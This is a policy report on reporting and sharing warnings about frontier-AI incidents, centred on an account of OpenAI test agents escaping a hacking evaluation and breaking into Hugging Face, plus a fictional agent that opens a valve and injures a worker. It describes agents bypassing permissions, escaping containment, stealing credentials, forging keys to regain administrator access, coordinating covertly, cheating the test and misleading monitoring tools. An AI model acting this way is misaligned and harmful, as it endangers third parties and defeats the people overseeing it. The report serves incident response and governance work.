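After the July attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia said that reporting such incidents was still voluntary and should become mandatory. He is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act and wants to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. Both were still proposals when The Indian Express covered them in early September 2026. The newspaper's short description mentions independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models but no reporting deadline, so a developer cannot yet plan around either bill.

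Subramanyam overlooked California's law, which was already in force. But that law covers so few events that he was nearly right about incidents like the one in July.

If Congress creates a reporting duty, developers may not have to prepare separate reports for every state. Each of the three laws allows a developer to comply by following a federal standard if the state has designated that standard as at least as strict as its own law. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to federal authorities. Illinois would also require the federal standard to include independent audits.

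### Notice within 24 hours

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research makes a stricter proposal in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). He wants developers to notify a government agency immediately after discovering an incident, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause, and require developers to improve their security.

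His definition of an incident is more unusual. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. The argument rests on specific claims, each with evidence. One claim might be that the system cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. An incident is any event that weakens one of these claims. If such a person used the system to find and exploit a flaw, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was harmed.

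This means staff judge severity in advance, when they have time to think. During an incident, they only have to check whether the event contradicts something the company has written. This test also covers near misses, which Ortega considers essential because the US reporting systems for aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms include them.

Under this definition, OpenAI might have had to give notice about six weeks before the break-in. If the company had claimed in writing that its test agents could not reach the internet without permission, the observations of late May would have contradicted the claim. But Ortega's proposal covers only systems that the public can use. He mentions in a footnote that developers could write such cases for internal systems too, and after July 2026 that extension looks more important than the 24-hour deadline.

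The developer writes the claims, which is the proposal's weak point. A company could promise little, in vague terms, and so have few incidents to report, while one that made many precise claims would have to report more often than a careless competitor. Someone outside the company would therefore need to review the case before release. Ortega supports his proposal mainly by comparing AI with other dangerous industries, but that comparison cannot show how many reports the definition would produce for AI.

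### Whether early reports are reliable

Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the 72-hour deadline as one of the most contentious points in the RAISE Act negotiations. The deadline survived the later amendments, though *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says they brought the act closer to California's law in other respects. Developers mainly object that short deadlines lead to premature and unreliable reports.

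The July investigation gives this objection some support. The Indian Express quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, as saying the team's view of the incident changed "in big ways" over six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. They also relied on AI tools to read the transcripts, and the rogue agents' reasoning often misled those tools. Anyone who had to explain the agents' behaviour within 24 hours would probably have got it wrong.

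A first notice does not have to explain the behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum criticises deadlines that assume a finished analysis of causes or effects, but the state laws do not assume one. Illinois requires only the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, and a short, plain statement of what happened. The EU code does call for a root cause analysis, but developers can add to their first report in the four-weekly updates and the final report.

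Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July shows that an incomplete notice can be useful. The company guessed wrongly about the model, but its account of the break-in was accurate, and OpenAI contacted it the next day. If Hugging Face had waited until it could name the attacker, other organisations would have had less time to check their own systems.

Early errors need correcting. All three state laws allow a developer to amend its report when it learns more, but none requires it to, so a mistaken first notice could stay on file indefinitely. The EU requires updates, which is better for anyone who has to act on the reports.

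Companies may also fear that an early report will count against them in court. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. While this is uncertain, a company's lawyers have a reason to delay the report until they have checked every sentence.

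### Whether broad triggers bury the signal

The industry also objects that a broad definition would produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones. Some independent researchers share this concern. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that broad or ambiguous rules can discourage people from taking part or swamp the system with poor data. They recommend requiring reports only for a narrow set of severe events at first, and making reports of other events voluntary.

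Their advice concerns systems that collect reports over time so that regulators can spot patterns, as drug regulators do with side effects. Vague reports lower the quality of the data, and a week's delay seldom matters. The case for a narrow definition is weaker for warnings to an organisation under attack, because a week's delay can do more harm than vague wording.

The number of reports also depends on which events count as reportable. If every alert from an automated monitor led to a report, officials could hardly keep up. Confirmed losses of control are much rarer. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80. Even if that figure is right and other developers had similar numbers, a small office could read the few hundred short reports that would result, though it would need staff who could recognise the few that called for action.

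The forum's alternative is to share near misses voluntarily. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. But in May 2026 the exchange was still a pilot among those companies, and the forum was only exploring how to share information with governments, so a cyber agency or a hospital could not rely on it for a warning.

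The narrow definitions in the state laws have the opposite problem. If three of the four kinds of incident require injury or catastrophic harm, the offices may receive almost no reports for years, and their staff will get little practice. A workable compromise would keep the formal report for serious events and add a short, early notice with a lower threshold. The developer would send that notice whenever it had good reason to think an agent had reached someone else's systems, then follow it with a fuller report or a withdrawal.

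### One discovery, several deadlines

Suppose that H4, the model behind Halden's fictional Fieldwork service, counts as a frontier model in all three states, that Halden earns more than $500 million a year, and that the EU rules also cover the accident. Halden has signed the EU code and written a national security case, which includes the claim that Fieldwork cannot operate valves.

At 02:00 on Tuesday 2 February 2027, a Fieldwork agent bypasses its permissions and opens a valve while a technician is repairing the pipe. The water knocks him over and breaks his leg. The utility at first assumes a colleague opened the valve. At 09:00, Halden's monitoring shows an agent using the valve connection. At 15:00, the utility phones to report the injury, and Halden's duty lead finds the matching command in the log. Halden now has a reasonable belief that it has lost control of a model and that someone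 has been hurt.

| Rule | Clock starts | Latest notice | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's proposal | Tuesday 09:00 | Wednesday 3 February, 09:00 | A government agency |
| The three states, if other people are in imminent danger | Tuesday 15:00 | Wednesday 3 February, 15:00 | The appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU code, if the damage to the water supply is serious and irreversible | Tuesday 15:00 | Thursday 4 February | AI Office |
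| New York | Tuesday 15:00 | Friday 5 February, 15:00 | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Tuesday 15:00 | Friday 5 February, 15:00 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| EU code, for serious harm to health | Tuesday 15:00 | Wednesday 17 February | AI Office |
| California | Tuesday 15:00 | Wednesday 17 February | Office of Emergency Services |

If Halden's engineers did not formally confirm the cause until 17:00 on Friday, the company might argue that its New York deadline was 17:00 on Monday 8 February. It could not make that argument in Illinois. Since Halden must report to Illinois by Friday, it would gain very little by delaying its reports to New York until Monday or to California until the 17th.

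The table omits the other ten utilities that use Fieldwork because none of these rules requires Halden to call them. But the same agents may be able to reach their valves, and each duty manager can disconnect the gateway in a minute. So Halden's agreement with the utilities should require a call as soon as monitoring shows an agent using a connection it has no permission to use. In this case, that would be at 09:00, six hours before anyone at Halden hears about the broken leg.

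## What the first warning and later updates should contain

When Halden's duty lead phones the other ten utilities, each duty manager has a minute or two to decide whether to disconnect the gateway. The call and the written warning that follows should both give the facts in the order the manager needs them.

| Item | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| What is happening | Whether to treat this as an emergency, and who should deal with it |
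| What the system can reach | Which systems to disconnect, and whom to call next |
| What it can do with its safeguards off | How strong the defences have to be |
| What stops it | What to do now, and whether the responder or the developer must do it |
| What makes things worse | Which obvious steps to hold back |
| What nobody knows yet | Where to look, and how much margin to leave |
| When the next update comes | Whether to wait for better information or act without it |

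If one step is urgent and easy to undo, the message should begin with it. "Disconnect gateway F now" fits in a subject line, and the details can follow while somebody disconnects the gateway.

The description of what an AI system can reach should include any services it could enter with credentials it has already taken. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents in the July 2026 attack collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud storage, code repositories, internal messaging platform and VPN (the private network staff use to log in remotely). A list of servers with visible damage would have left out most of these. A responder who knew about the messaging platform would also have stopped using it to discuss the attack.

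The warning should also describe what the model can do without its filters. The July agents used unreported software flaws, so a company that had installed every published fix would still have been vulnerable.

Stopping the agents is different from blocking one of their routes. After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI removed the credentials the agents had shared, closed the flaws it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. If OpenAI had said on 6 July that it had stopped the agents, outsiders would have relaxed too early.

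Some steps that look sensible do damage. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a signing key and forging code that earlier agents had left in a store anyone on the network could read, and used them to make themselves administrators again. Responders therefore have to remove such files as well as the accounts, but they should copy the files first.

Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the attack log because the commercial AI models it tried refused much of the work. Forlini reports that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A warning could advise the next victim to use such a model from the start.

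Updates should be frequent enough to keep up with the attack. In July the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so waiting until the next day to send an update would have been too slow during the attack.

### Separating observation from inference

An observation is something that a person, log or file recorded. An inference is an explanation of it, and it needs a confidence level.

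The discoveries of 20 July show how confidence can rise within a day. The Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files could have meant an attack, or merely that the agents had collected passwords that were publicly available online. Hugging Face's reply about two credentials it had replaced raised the possibility of a shared incident. The evidence for a link became much stronger when Hugging Face added that it had seen OpenAI's hostname and the same outside storage account.

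A warning could have gone out at any of these points if it included the evidence for its conclusion. Hugging Face would learn little from "high confidence" alone, but adding "because your logs contain our server's name" would let the company check the claim itself.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) labels claims as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. These labels are short enough to use under pressure. But "assessed" can mean anything from a near-certainty to a guess, so each assessed claim also needs a confidence level (high, medium or low) and a note of what would change it.

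Even a low-confidence warning is reason enough for a cheap step such as replacing a password.

### Securing evidence before an explanation settles

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) divides the early response into four periods. It is an early-stage proposal, published to invite criticism.

- In the first six hours, the developer secures logs, records which versions of the model and test were running, saves the full sequence of prompts and outputs, and limits who can alter any of this.
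- By 24 hours, it writes a preliminary report that ranks competing explanations, gives confidence levels, lists missing evidence and keeps any disagreement among the investigators.
- By 48 hours, experts assess the consequences, and officials decide what to do about them.
- By 72 hours, the developer and officials tell the public what they can.

Evidence comes first because a developer is under commercial and political pressure to produce a coherent story, and its staff may stop collecting evidence that does not fit. OpenAI's response to the outage of early July shows a milder version of this problem. Its responders were right to save the damaged service's storage, but OpenAI settled on an explanation without using that evidence, and the tests resumed two days later, before the leaders in charge had understood the message board.

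OpenAI arranged for the files that the agents had left on the outside service to be preserved as well as taken down, and on 20 July this evidence helped find the victim. If OpenAI had only had the files deleted, to protect anyone whose passwords they contained, finding the victim might have taken longer.

Hugging Face also benefited from copying logs before cleaning up. While shutting the agents out, it retrieved some of their logs from the outside server they were using as a base. It used those logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions in its technical timeline, which Schneier quotes at length.

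Two parts of Xiyue's schedule are poorly suited to an attack like this one. First, the developer checks early on whether it can reproduce the behaviour, which would be reckless with agents that have just broken out of a test, unless it has contained them first. Second, officials don't consider whether to warn outsiders until the second day. That may work when a developer finds a worrying output that has hurt nobody, but an organisation already under attack cannot wait that long.

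### Which information goes to whom

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes who should receive each kind of safety information. Only the government would receive details of how a developer trains its models and where customers use them. The government, other developers and independent experts would all receive evidence of harms, near misses and dangerous abilities, along with information about safeguards, monitoring and internal procedures. To discourage free-riding, a developer would receive reports only if it also contributed them.

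The division protects commercially sensitive material and still lets competitors learn from each other's accidents. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that specialist agencies may be better recipients than a single office. For example, cyber information could go to a cyber agency.

They had regular reporting in mind, however, and did not include affected organisations among the recipients. Hugging Face would have received nothing directly in July unless it had joined as a contributing developer. An emergency manager would not directly receive the list of places where customers use a model either, because that list is shared only with government, and someone there would have to pass it on.

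Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, as they did in July. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. This is a training detail, which would go only to the government, but any defender would also want to know it because it is a reason to expect the agents to try again after a setback.

In an emergency, it is easier to sort information by the decision it helps someone make. An affected organisation should get whatever it needs to limit the harm to itself, even if some of it is normally confidential. A cyber agency should get the same facts and the names of everyone else affected. Other developers need to know what behaviour to look for in their own tests. The public needs to know what to do, whether the developer has restricted the system, and when to expect the next update. Instructions for repeating the attack should go only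 to people who need them to fix something.

### How the public account changed between 16 July and 26 August

Hugging Face published its first notice on 16 July and a technical timeline, which it later edited, on 27 July. OpenAI published a statement on 21 July, updated it on 28 and 29 July, gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and published its full report on 26 August. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the first notice the victim's view and says OpenAI's statement supplied the part of the account that Hugging Face could not.

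| First version | What changed | What a responder could have got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July, Hugging Face: the agents got in through two ways of running code. | 27 July: they first made a server reveal its files, including passwords, and ran code later. | Looking only for unexpected code, and missing the theft of passwords |
| 16 July, Hugging Face: the model is unknown, either a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. | 21 July: the models were OpenAI's, in an internal test. | Looking for a criminal who was using somebody's model |
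| 16 July, Hugging Face: no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing datasets. | 27 July: the agents passed results through datasets they controlled. 26 August: they copied some private data into a public one. | Not searching public datasets for stolen data |
| 21 July, OpenAI: the agents escaped through a flaw in an unnamed package service. | 28 July: the service was Artifactory, made by JFrog. | Running the same software without checking it |
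| 21 July, OpenAI: one model was "pre-release" and "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. | 28 July: OpenAI never meant to release it. 26 August: it was comparable in scale to Sol. | Preparing for the launch of a much larger model |
| 21 July, OpenAI: its security team discovered the activity internally. | August: the alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. | Relying on OpenAI's monitoring to notice attacks on others |
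| 21 July, OpenAI: the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. | 26 August: many already had the answer and carried on. | Expecting the agents to leave once they had it |
| 27 July, Hugging Face: "the agent" carried out the intrusion. | 26 August: Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. | Stopping one agent and thinking the attack was over |
| 27 July, Hugging Face: the five customer datasets held test answers. | 30 July: their names and files suggest a connection with the test. | Assuming that the answers had leaked |
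| 28 July, OpenAI: it had deactivated the research model. | 26 August: another version from the same family had run until 29 July. | Treating the source of the attack as gone |

Few of the first versions were false, but several were easy to misread. The 19 July alert came from inside OpenAI, but according to the company's report, the activity that triggered it played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used the Black Hat talk to show that OpenAI learned the rest only by contacting Hugging Face.

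The claim about the agents' motive needed more revision. The test asks an agent to retrieve a hidden answer, and OpenAI's August summary says most of the agents had already obtained theirs by cheating. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed that the scoring also checked how they had found the answer. Some had stopped working on their own task and were gathering access and passwords for the group. The July statement's phrase "narrow testing goal" was an inference, which OpenAI introduced with "All evidence suggests" five weeks before it published its findings.

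The corrections most useful to other companies were the route into Hugging Face and the name Artifactory. Elastic, a security company, used the timeline to match each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, pointed readers to JFrog's release notes, which list eight flaws. OpenAI had a reason to leave the name out on 21 July, because it was still working with the vendor on a fix. But it could have given administrators somewhere to start by advising them to check any service that fetches software packages for them.

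In its first notice, Hugging Face said it had not finished its check on customer data and advised users to replace their access tokens. Users could do this without knowing who the attacker was.

### A constructed warning and update

The warning below is an invented example of what OpenAI could have sent on 20 July, after Hugging Face's reply. The times in it are also invented, but the facts come from OpenAI's report and its statement of the following day.

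> **Constructed example: first warning to Hugging Face's security team, 20 July 2026, 16:00 UTC**<br>
> **What is happening:** AI agents from an OpenAI hacking test carried out the intrusion you disclosed on 16 July. We have high confidence in this because your credentials are among files the agents stored outside our network, and our server name is in your logs.<br>
> **Reach:** The agents have held Hugging Face credentials and gained administrator access to some of our own systems.<br>
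> **Abilities:** They can exploit software flaws that nobody has reported. Their usual safeguards were off. You should expect many agents.<br>
> **What stops them:** We have stopped the test and are cutting off its internet access. Some other work with these models continues. We ask you to replace every credential that the affected servers could read.<br>
> **What makes it worse:** It would make things worse to delete the agents' files before copying them, leave the files in place afterwards, or email us live credentials. We ask you to send credential fingerprints instead.<br>
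> **Not known:** We don't know what the agents took, whether they left a way back in, or who else they reached.<br>
> **Next update:** We will update you at 20:00 UTC today, even if nothing has changed. Our duty lead answers day and night at [number].

The most uncomfortable sentence to include is about other work with the same models, which OpenAI's teams did not report fully shut down until 23 July. A communications department would probably want to cut this sentence, but without it Hugging Face might assume that the danger had passed.

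The update below is from nine days later and leaves out the messages in between.

> This constructed example is an update sent to Hugging Face and the owners of four other services on 29 July 2026 at 18:00 UTC: "We are correcting yesterday's announcement that we had deactivated the research model behind the attack. We have since found another version from the same family still running, and stopped it. We are searching for more. If you relaxed any precautions because of our announcement, please restore them. We have now confirmed that the agents used four accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. Our review is not finished, and we don't know whether it will find more accounts. If you run Artifactory, please install JFrog's latest fixes, because the agents used a flaw in it to reach the internet. We will send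 the next update on 30 July at 18:00 UTC."

The correction comes first because someone may already have acted on the mistake. OpenAI's actual update of 29 July described its work with outside advisers but did not mention the extra version.

### Common faults

The sentences in this table are constructed, but the facts in them come from the July incident.

| Fault | Weak version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
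| Jargon | "An HDF5 external raw-storage read exposed the pod environment." | "The agents uploaded a file that made your server reveal its passwords. Replace them all." |
| False reassurance | "Our controls blocked 84 attempts to reach stored keys." | "The agents read a store that held 136 keys. Our controls blocked 84 other attempts." |
| Too much raw data | "Attached: a log of 17,613 actions." | "Attached: the accounts they used, and when. The full log is available if you need it." |
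| Silent correction | "The agents first got in by reading files." | "Corrected 27 July: on 16 July we wrote that the agents got in by running code. They read files first. Please check for both." |

Technical terms are sometimes necessary. The engineer who has to find the flaw, for example, needs the exact name of the file format. That name belongs in an annex, and the sentence that tells a manager what to do should be clear without it.

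False reassurance is hard to spot because each statement in a warning may be true. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that Hugging Face's count of five customer datasets doesn't cover the whole intrusion, which also reached an internal database, production servers and source code. The company found that no unauthorised software had gone out to users, but the agents had obtained permission to change some of its code. A warning should therefore state in separate sentences what the agents accessed, what they changed and what they published.

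A full log can make the harmful actions hard to find. In the Hugging Face intrusion, most of the agents' actions failed. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show when the agents were busiest (7,677 actions on 11 July) but not which actions did harm. Analysts will eventually want the full log, but the duty manager who receives the first warning needs a list of accounts to close.

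Durations can also be misread. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent two and a half of those inside Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) misreported the two and a half days as time an agent spent in the company's systems before attacking. Anyone who believed that would have searched for a quiet period that never happened. Hugging Face later corrected its wording, but giving start and end times, with the time zone, would have prevented the mistake.

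OpenAI corrected its July statement by adding dated updates at the top and leaving the original text below, so a reader who skipped to the main account still read the old claims. Hugging Face changed its text in place, and Forlini described its clarification about Modal as a quiet update. A reader who had saved the earlier version might never have learned of the change. A developer can avoid both problems by correcting the sentence in place, adding a dated note of what it used to say, and sending that note to everyone who received the original. Numbering each version also lets responders on a call quickly check that they are all reading the same one.

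## Protecting trade secrets and dangerous details

Before a developer sends out a warning, its lawyers and security staff will want to cut parts of it, and some of those cuts are sensible. But "confidential" can refer to at least six different worries, and a protection that addresses one may not address another. A confidentiality agreement can ease a company's fears about competitors, but it won't stop a thief from breaking into the recipient's email.

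| Reason for holding back | What the responder loses | Protection that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Clues to how the system will behave | An agreement that limits use to the emergency |
| Theft of the model weights | Where the model runs, and who can cut it off | Few recipients and secure storage |
| Details that would help attackers | Which flaw the system is using | The effect and the countermeasure for everyone at risk, the method only for whoever must fix the flaw |
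| Personal data | Whose accounts and records the system has reached | Masking the names that the recipient does not need |
| Legal liability | The developer's early guesses about what went wrong | Laws that restrict the use of shared information in lawsuits and enforcement |
| Competition law | Warnings from one developer to another | A legal exemption, and rules that keep prices and product plans out of the exchange |

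A trade secret is information that has value because competitors don't know it. The law protects it only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that emails its training methods to a water utility without any agreement may weaken its claim to that protection. The utility usually needs only a prediction of how the agents will behave, which reveals very little about the methods.

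A responder also doesn't need a copy of the weights. Information about where the model runs is harder to share safely, because the details a cloud company would use to cut the model off would also help a thief choose a target. The Fieldwork sheet mentions two data centres of one cloud company but leaves out their addresses, which the duty staff at Halden and the cloud company can keep.

Transcripts and logs often contain customers' names, messages and passwords. The developer can usually replace these with codes, but a victim that has to warn its own users needs their real account names. European data protection law can allow the developer to share them, since it recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data.

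Fear of liability probably hinders responders most in the first hours, because lawyers are most likely to strike out inferences such as "Our agents may have taken your passwords," which would help a victim but could be used against the sender in court.

An outsider can't easily tell why a detail was withheld, and a company may cite security when it really fears embarrassment. The developer can easily address this by marking each omission with the reason for it and the name of someone who can lift it: "We are withholding details of the flaw until the vendor has a fix. Our duty lead can release them." The recipient then knows that something is missing and whom to ask for it.

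### Sharing part of a secret

Security teams already label sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of markings that show how widely the recipient may share a message. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. The examples below are for Halden's fictional valve accident.

| Label | Who may see the message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who received it | The commands that get round Fieldwork's permissions |
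| Amber, strict | Colleagues in the recipient's organisation who need it | The account that the agent used at this utility |
| Amber | The same colleagues, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Which pumps and valves to check by hand |
| Green | The recipient's professional community, but not the public | Warning signs for all water utilities |
| Clear | Anyone | "Halden has suspended Fieldwork" |

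The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own, so the developer and the responder should write them into their agreement. Splitting a message that contains material at several levels also helps, because people tend to give the whole message the strictest label, and then nobody can forward the useful part.

Intelligence agencies split their reports with a "tearline", below which the text omits sources and methods. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests using tearlines to pass government intelligence to AI developers, or giving some of the developers' staff security clearances. Cleared staff would learn more, but they would need access to special facilities and could tell few of their colleagues. A developer with secrets of its own faces the same choice between sharing full details with a few people and telling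 a larger group only what they need.

Most responders can act on a description of what the AI system can do, without knowing how it does it. For example, a duty manager can act on "it can make itself an administrator on any machine running this software, so disconnect those machines" without seeing any details of the attack. But the engineer who repairs the flaw eventually needs the method, or at least a test that shows whether the repair works. Even without the method, naming the software narrows an attacker's search, which matters more now that AI systems can find flaws themselves.

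A developer that refuses to send a document may still agree to show it in a secure viewing room, which can be a physical room or a locked-down remote connection. Visitors read the material on the developer's equipment and cannot take a copy. This works for investigators who have a week to read, but not for a duty manager who needs to take a list of 40 account names back to the control room. Investigators' findings may still need cutting before publication, and the outside investigators' report on the July attack appeared with redactions.

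An intermediary can help when the developer mainly wants to hide its identity. Mitch and colleagues describe how the US cyber agency CISA does this through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which analyses and anonymises unclassified reports from companies, then shares them with others in industry. This works for warning about a common flaw, but not when a victim needs to speak to the company whose agents are inside the victim's network.

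An agreement can limit how a recipient later uses the information. It could let a utility use Halden's warning to protect its pumps, but not to bargain over the price of its next contract. Government recipients also need legal limits on disclosure, because competitors and journalists can request public records. California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records act.

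### Whether US law protects those who share

The main federal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the cyber agency with the same initials. As of November 2026, the act was due to expire on 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government and each other, and it protects them from liability and antitrust claims for doing so. According to Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025), the act also shields the shared information from federal public-records requests and restricts how regulators can use it.

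Congress originally gave the act ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, returned on 12 November, and lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that these short renewals make it hard for companies to plan. The current extension comes from a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September.

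Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explains that companies may still legally share information after the act lapses, but can no longer rely on its protections. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, says in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he has not seen much change in how companies share. He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. For AI failures, that effect is more worrying, because many of the organisations they could hit have never exchanged threat intelligence.

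The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 35 business associations support the provision, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version of the bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, opposes a long renewal unless Congress also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The act could receive another stopgap extension or lapse again. Developers and responders should therefore write confidentiality and limits on use into their own contracts. Those terms would survive a lapse, although a contract cannot replace an antitrust exemption.

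Even while it is in force, the act gives developers limited protection. It protects only the sharing of information about an attack, so it would not give OpenAI immunity for the break-in itself. It restricts regulators, but it allows the government to use the information it receives to prosecute computer fraud. Companies must also remove personal information unrelated to the threat before sharing anything.

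The act's definitions fit AI failures that involve an attack on a computer system better than those that don't. Congress had in mind information such as a server address that rogue agents used or a flaw they exploited, rather than a warning that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen. Daniel believes the existing wording could cover much of what AI requires, but he would add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Mitch and colleagues recommend that Congress state clearly that the protections apply to AI developers and to weaknesses specific to AI.

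### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The largest American developers have also built some protection by contract. The voluntary agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 limits the safety information they exchange to three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past its safeguards) or poisoned training data.
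- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission, and include information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

The agreement also lists nine permitted uses for what members learn: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, conducting safety research, writing safety guidance, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. For example, a company that hears about a new jailbreak may repair its own filters but may not use the information to make its product more attractive. The forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

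Limiting how responders use shared information addresses worries about trade secrets and competition fairly well, but the limit is hard to enforce because an engineer who has read about a rival's training problem can't forget it when she returns to her own work.

The agreement does much less for outside responders. The July agents' behaviour looks like a capability of concern, so OpenAI could have warned the other five members about it, but Hugging Face was not a member. Sharing with governments was still an idea in May 2026. The permitted use for incident response covers plans that companies make in advance, not requests for facts during an emergency.

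The forum also warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. That concern is fair for early signs and near misses, but it would be a poor reason to excuse a company from a required report because it had already told its competitors about the incident.

### The case for a dedicated centre

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda for the field, proposes a permanent organisation for this work. It would be modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a body through which companies in one industry exchange warnings. Finance, energy and healthcare already have ISACs. The agenda draws on more than 20 experts, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the field's priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

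Gekker and colleagues argue that existing cyber channels do not reliably collect AI incidents, remove the sensitive details and pass the rest to competing developers. Without that exchange, other companies don't learn of one company's failure until it happens to them. A few developers hold most of the critical knowledge, and slow exchanges are of little use because a weakness found today may be irrelevant within months. Gekker and colleagues regard the Frontier Model Forum as a partial solution with gaps in its membership, its depth on security and its daily operations.

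They want the centre to have tiers of access, enforceable limits on use and legal protection for reports made in good faith. They also point out that the centre would need strong security, because a single database of unrepaired weaknesses at every large developer would be very valuable to a thief.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) asks the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a similar centre to connect developers of the most advanced models with national security agencies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also promised an AI centre, but for critical infrastructure sectors, which mostly use AI rather than develop it. A failure like the one in July involves both groups, so the two centres would need to be connected.

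Mitch and colleagues are more cautious and would create a sharing centre only if developers showed a clear demand for one, because industry has largely ignored several of the platforms the government built for it. In a 2019 survey they cite, only 17% of respondents named sharing centres as their primary source of threat information. As a cheaper option, they suggest a special interest group for AI developers inside the existing centre for the IT industry.

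No one has tested whether an AI sharing centre would work, and the ranking in *AI Security Priorities* records the opinions of a small panel. Some of its authors also work for companies that sell AI security services. The paper discloses this and does not list the sharing centre among the recommendations that match those companies' products. The cautious option seems the better start, provided the group also runs a phone line for victims who are not members.

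### The chemical industry's emergency rule

Agreements and centres take months to set up, and an emergency may happen before they are ready. US chemical law has a rule for that situation. The formula of an industrial chemical can be a valuable secret, but a doctor may need it to treat someone who has swallowed or inhaled the product.

eCFR's *Disclosure of Trade Secret Information to Health Professionals*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, gives the procedure. Normally a health professional must ask in writing, explain why the identity of the chemical is needed, certify that the explanation is true, and include a confidentiality agreement. In a medical emergency the order changes:

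1. A treating physician or nurse determines that there is an emergency, that the patient has been exposed to the chemical, and that knowing its identity will help with diagnosis or treatment.
2. The company must disclose the identity immediately, if it knows it, and may not ask for any paperwork beforehand.
3. As soon as circumstances permit, the company may require a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement.

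The agreement may restrict the information to health purposes and provide for legal remedies if the clinician breaks it, but the company may not demand a penalty bond. A similar rule applies in workplaces, and NOAA's *Chemical Hazard Communication Summary* stresses that the clinician, not the company, uses professional judgement to decide whether there is an emergency. The company still has legal protection before the clinician signs, because disclosing such a secret is illegal in most states even without a signed agreement, according to LSU Law's *Trade Secrets*.

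### The Elk River spill

On 9 January 2014 a tank at Freedom Industries, a chemical company in Charleston, West Virginia, leaked into the Elk River just upstream of the intake that supplied tap water to about 300,000 people. The company identified the chemical as MCHM, which coal producers use to clean coal. That evening, officials told residents not to drink, cook with or wash in the water. Freedom first estimated the leak at about 1,000 gallons, but the estimate later rose to 10,000.

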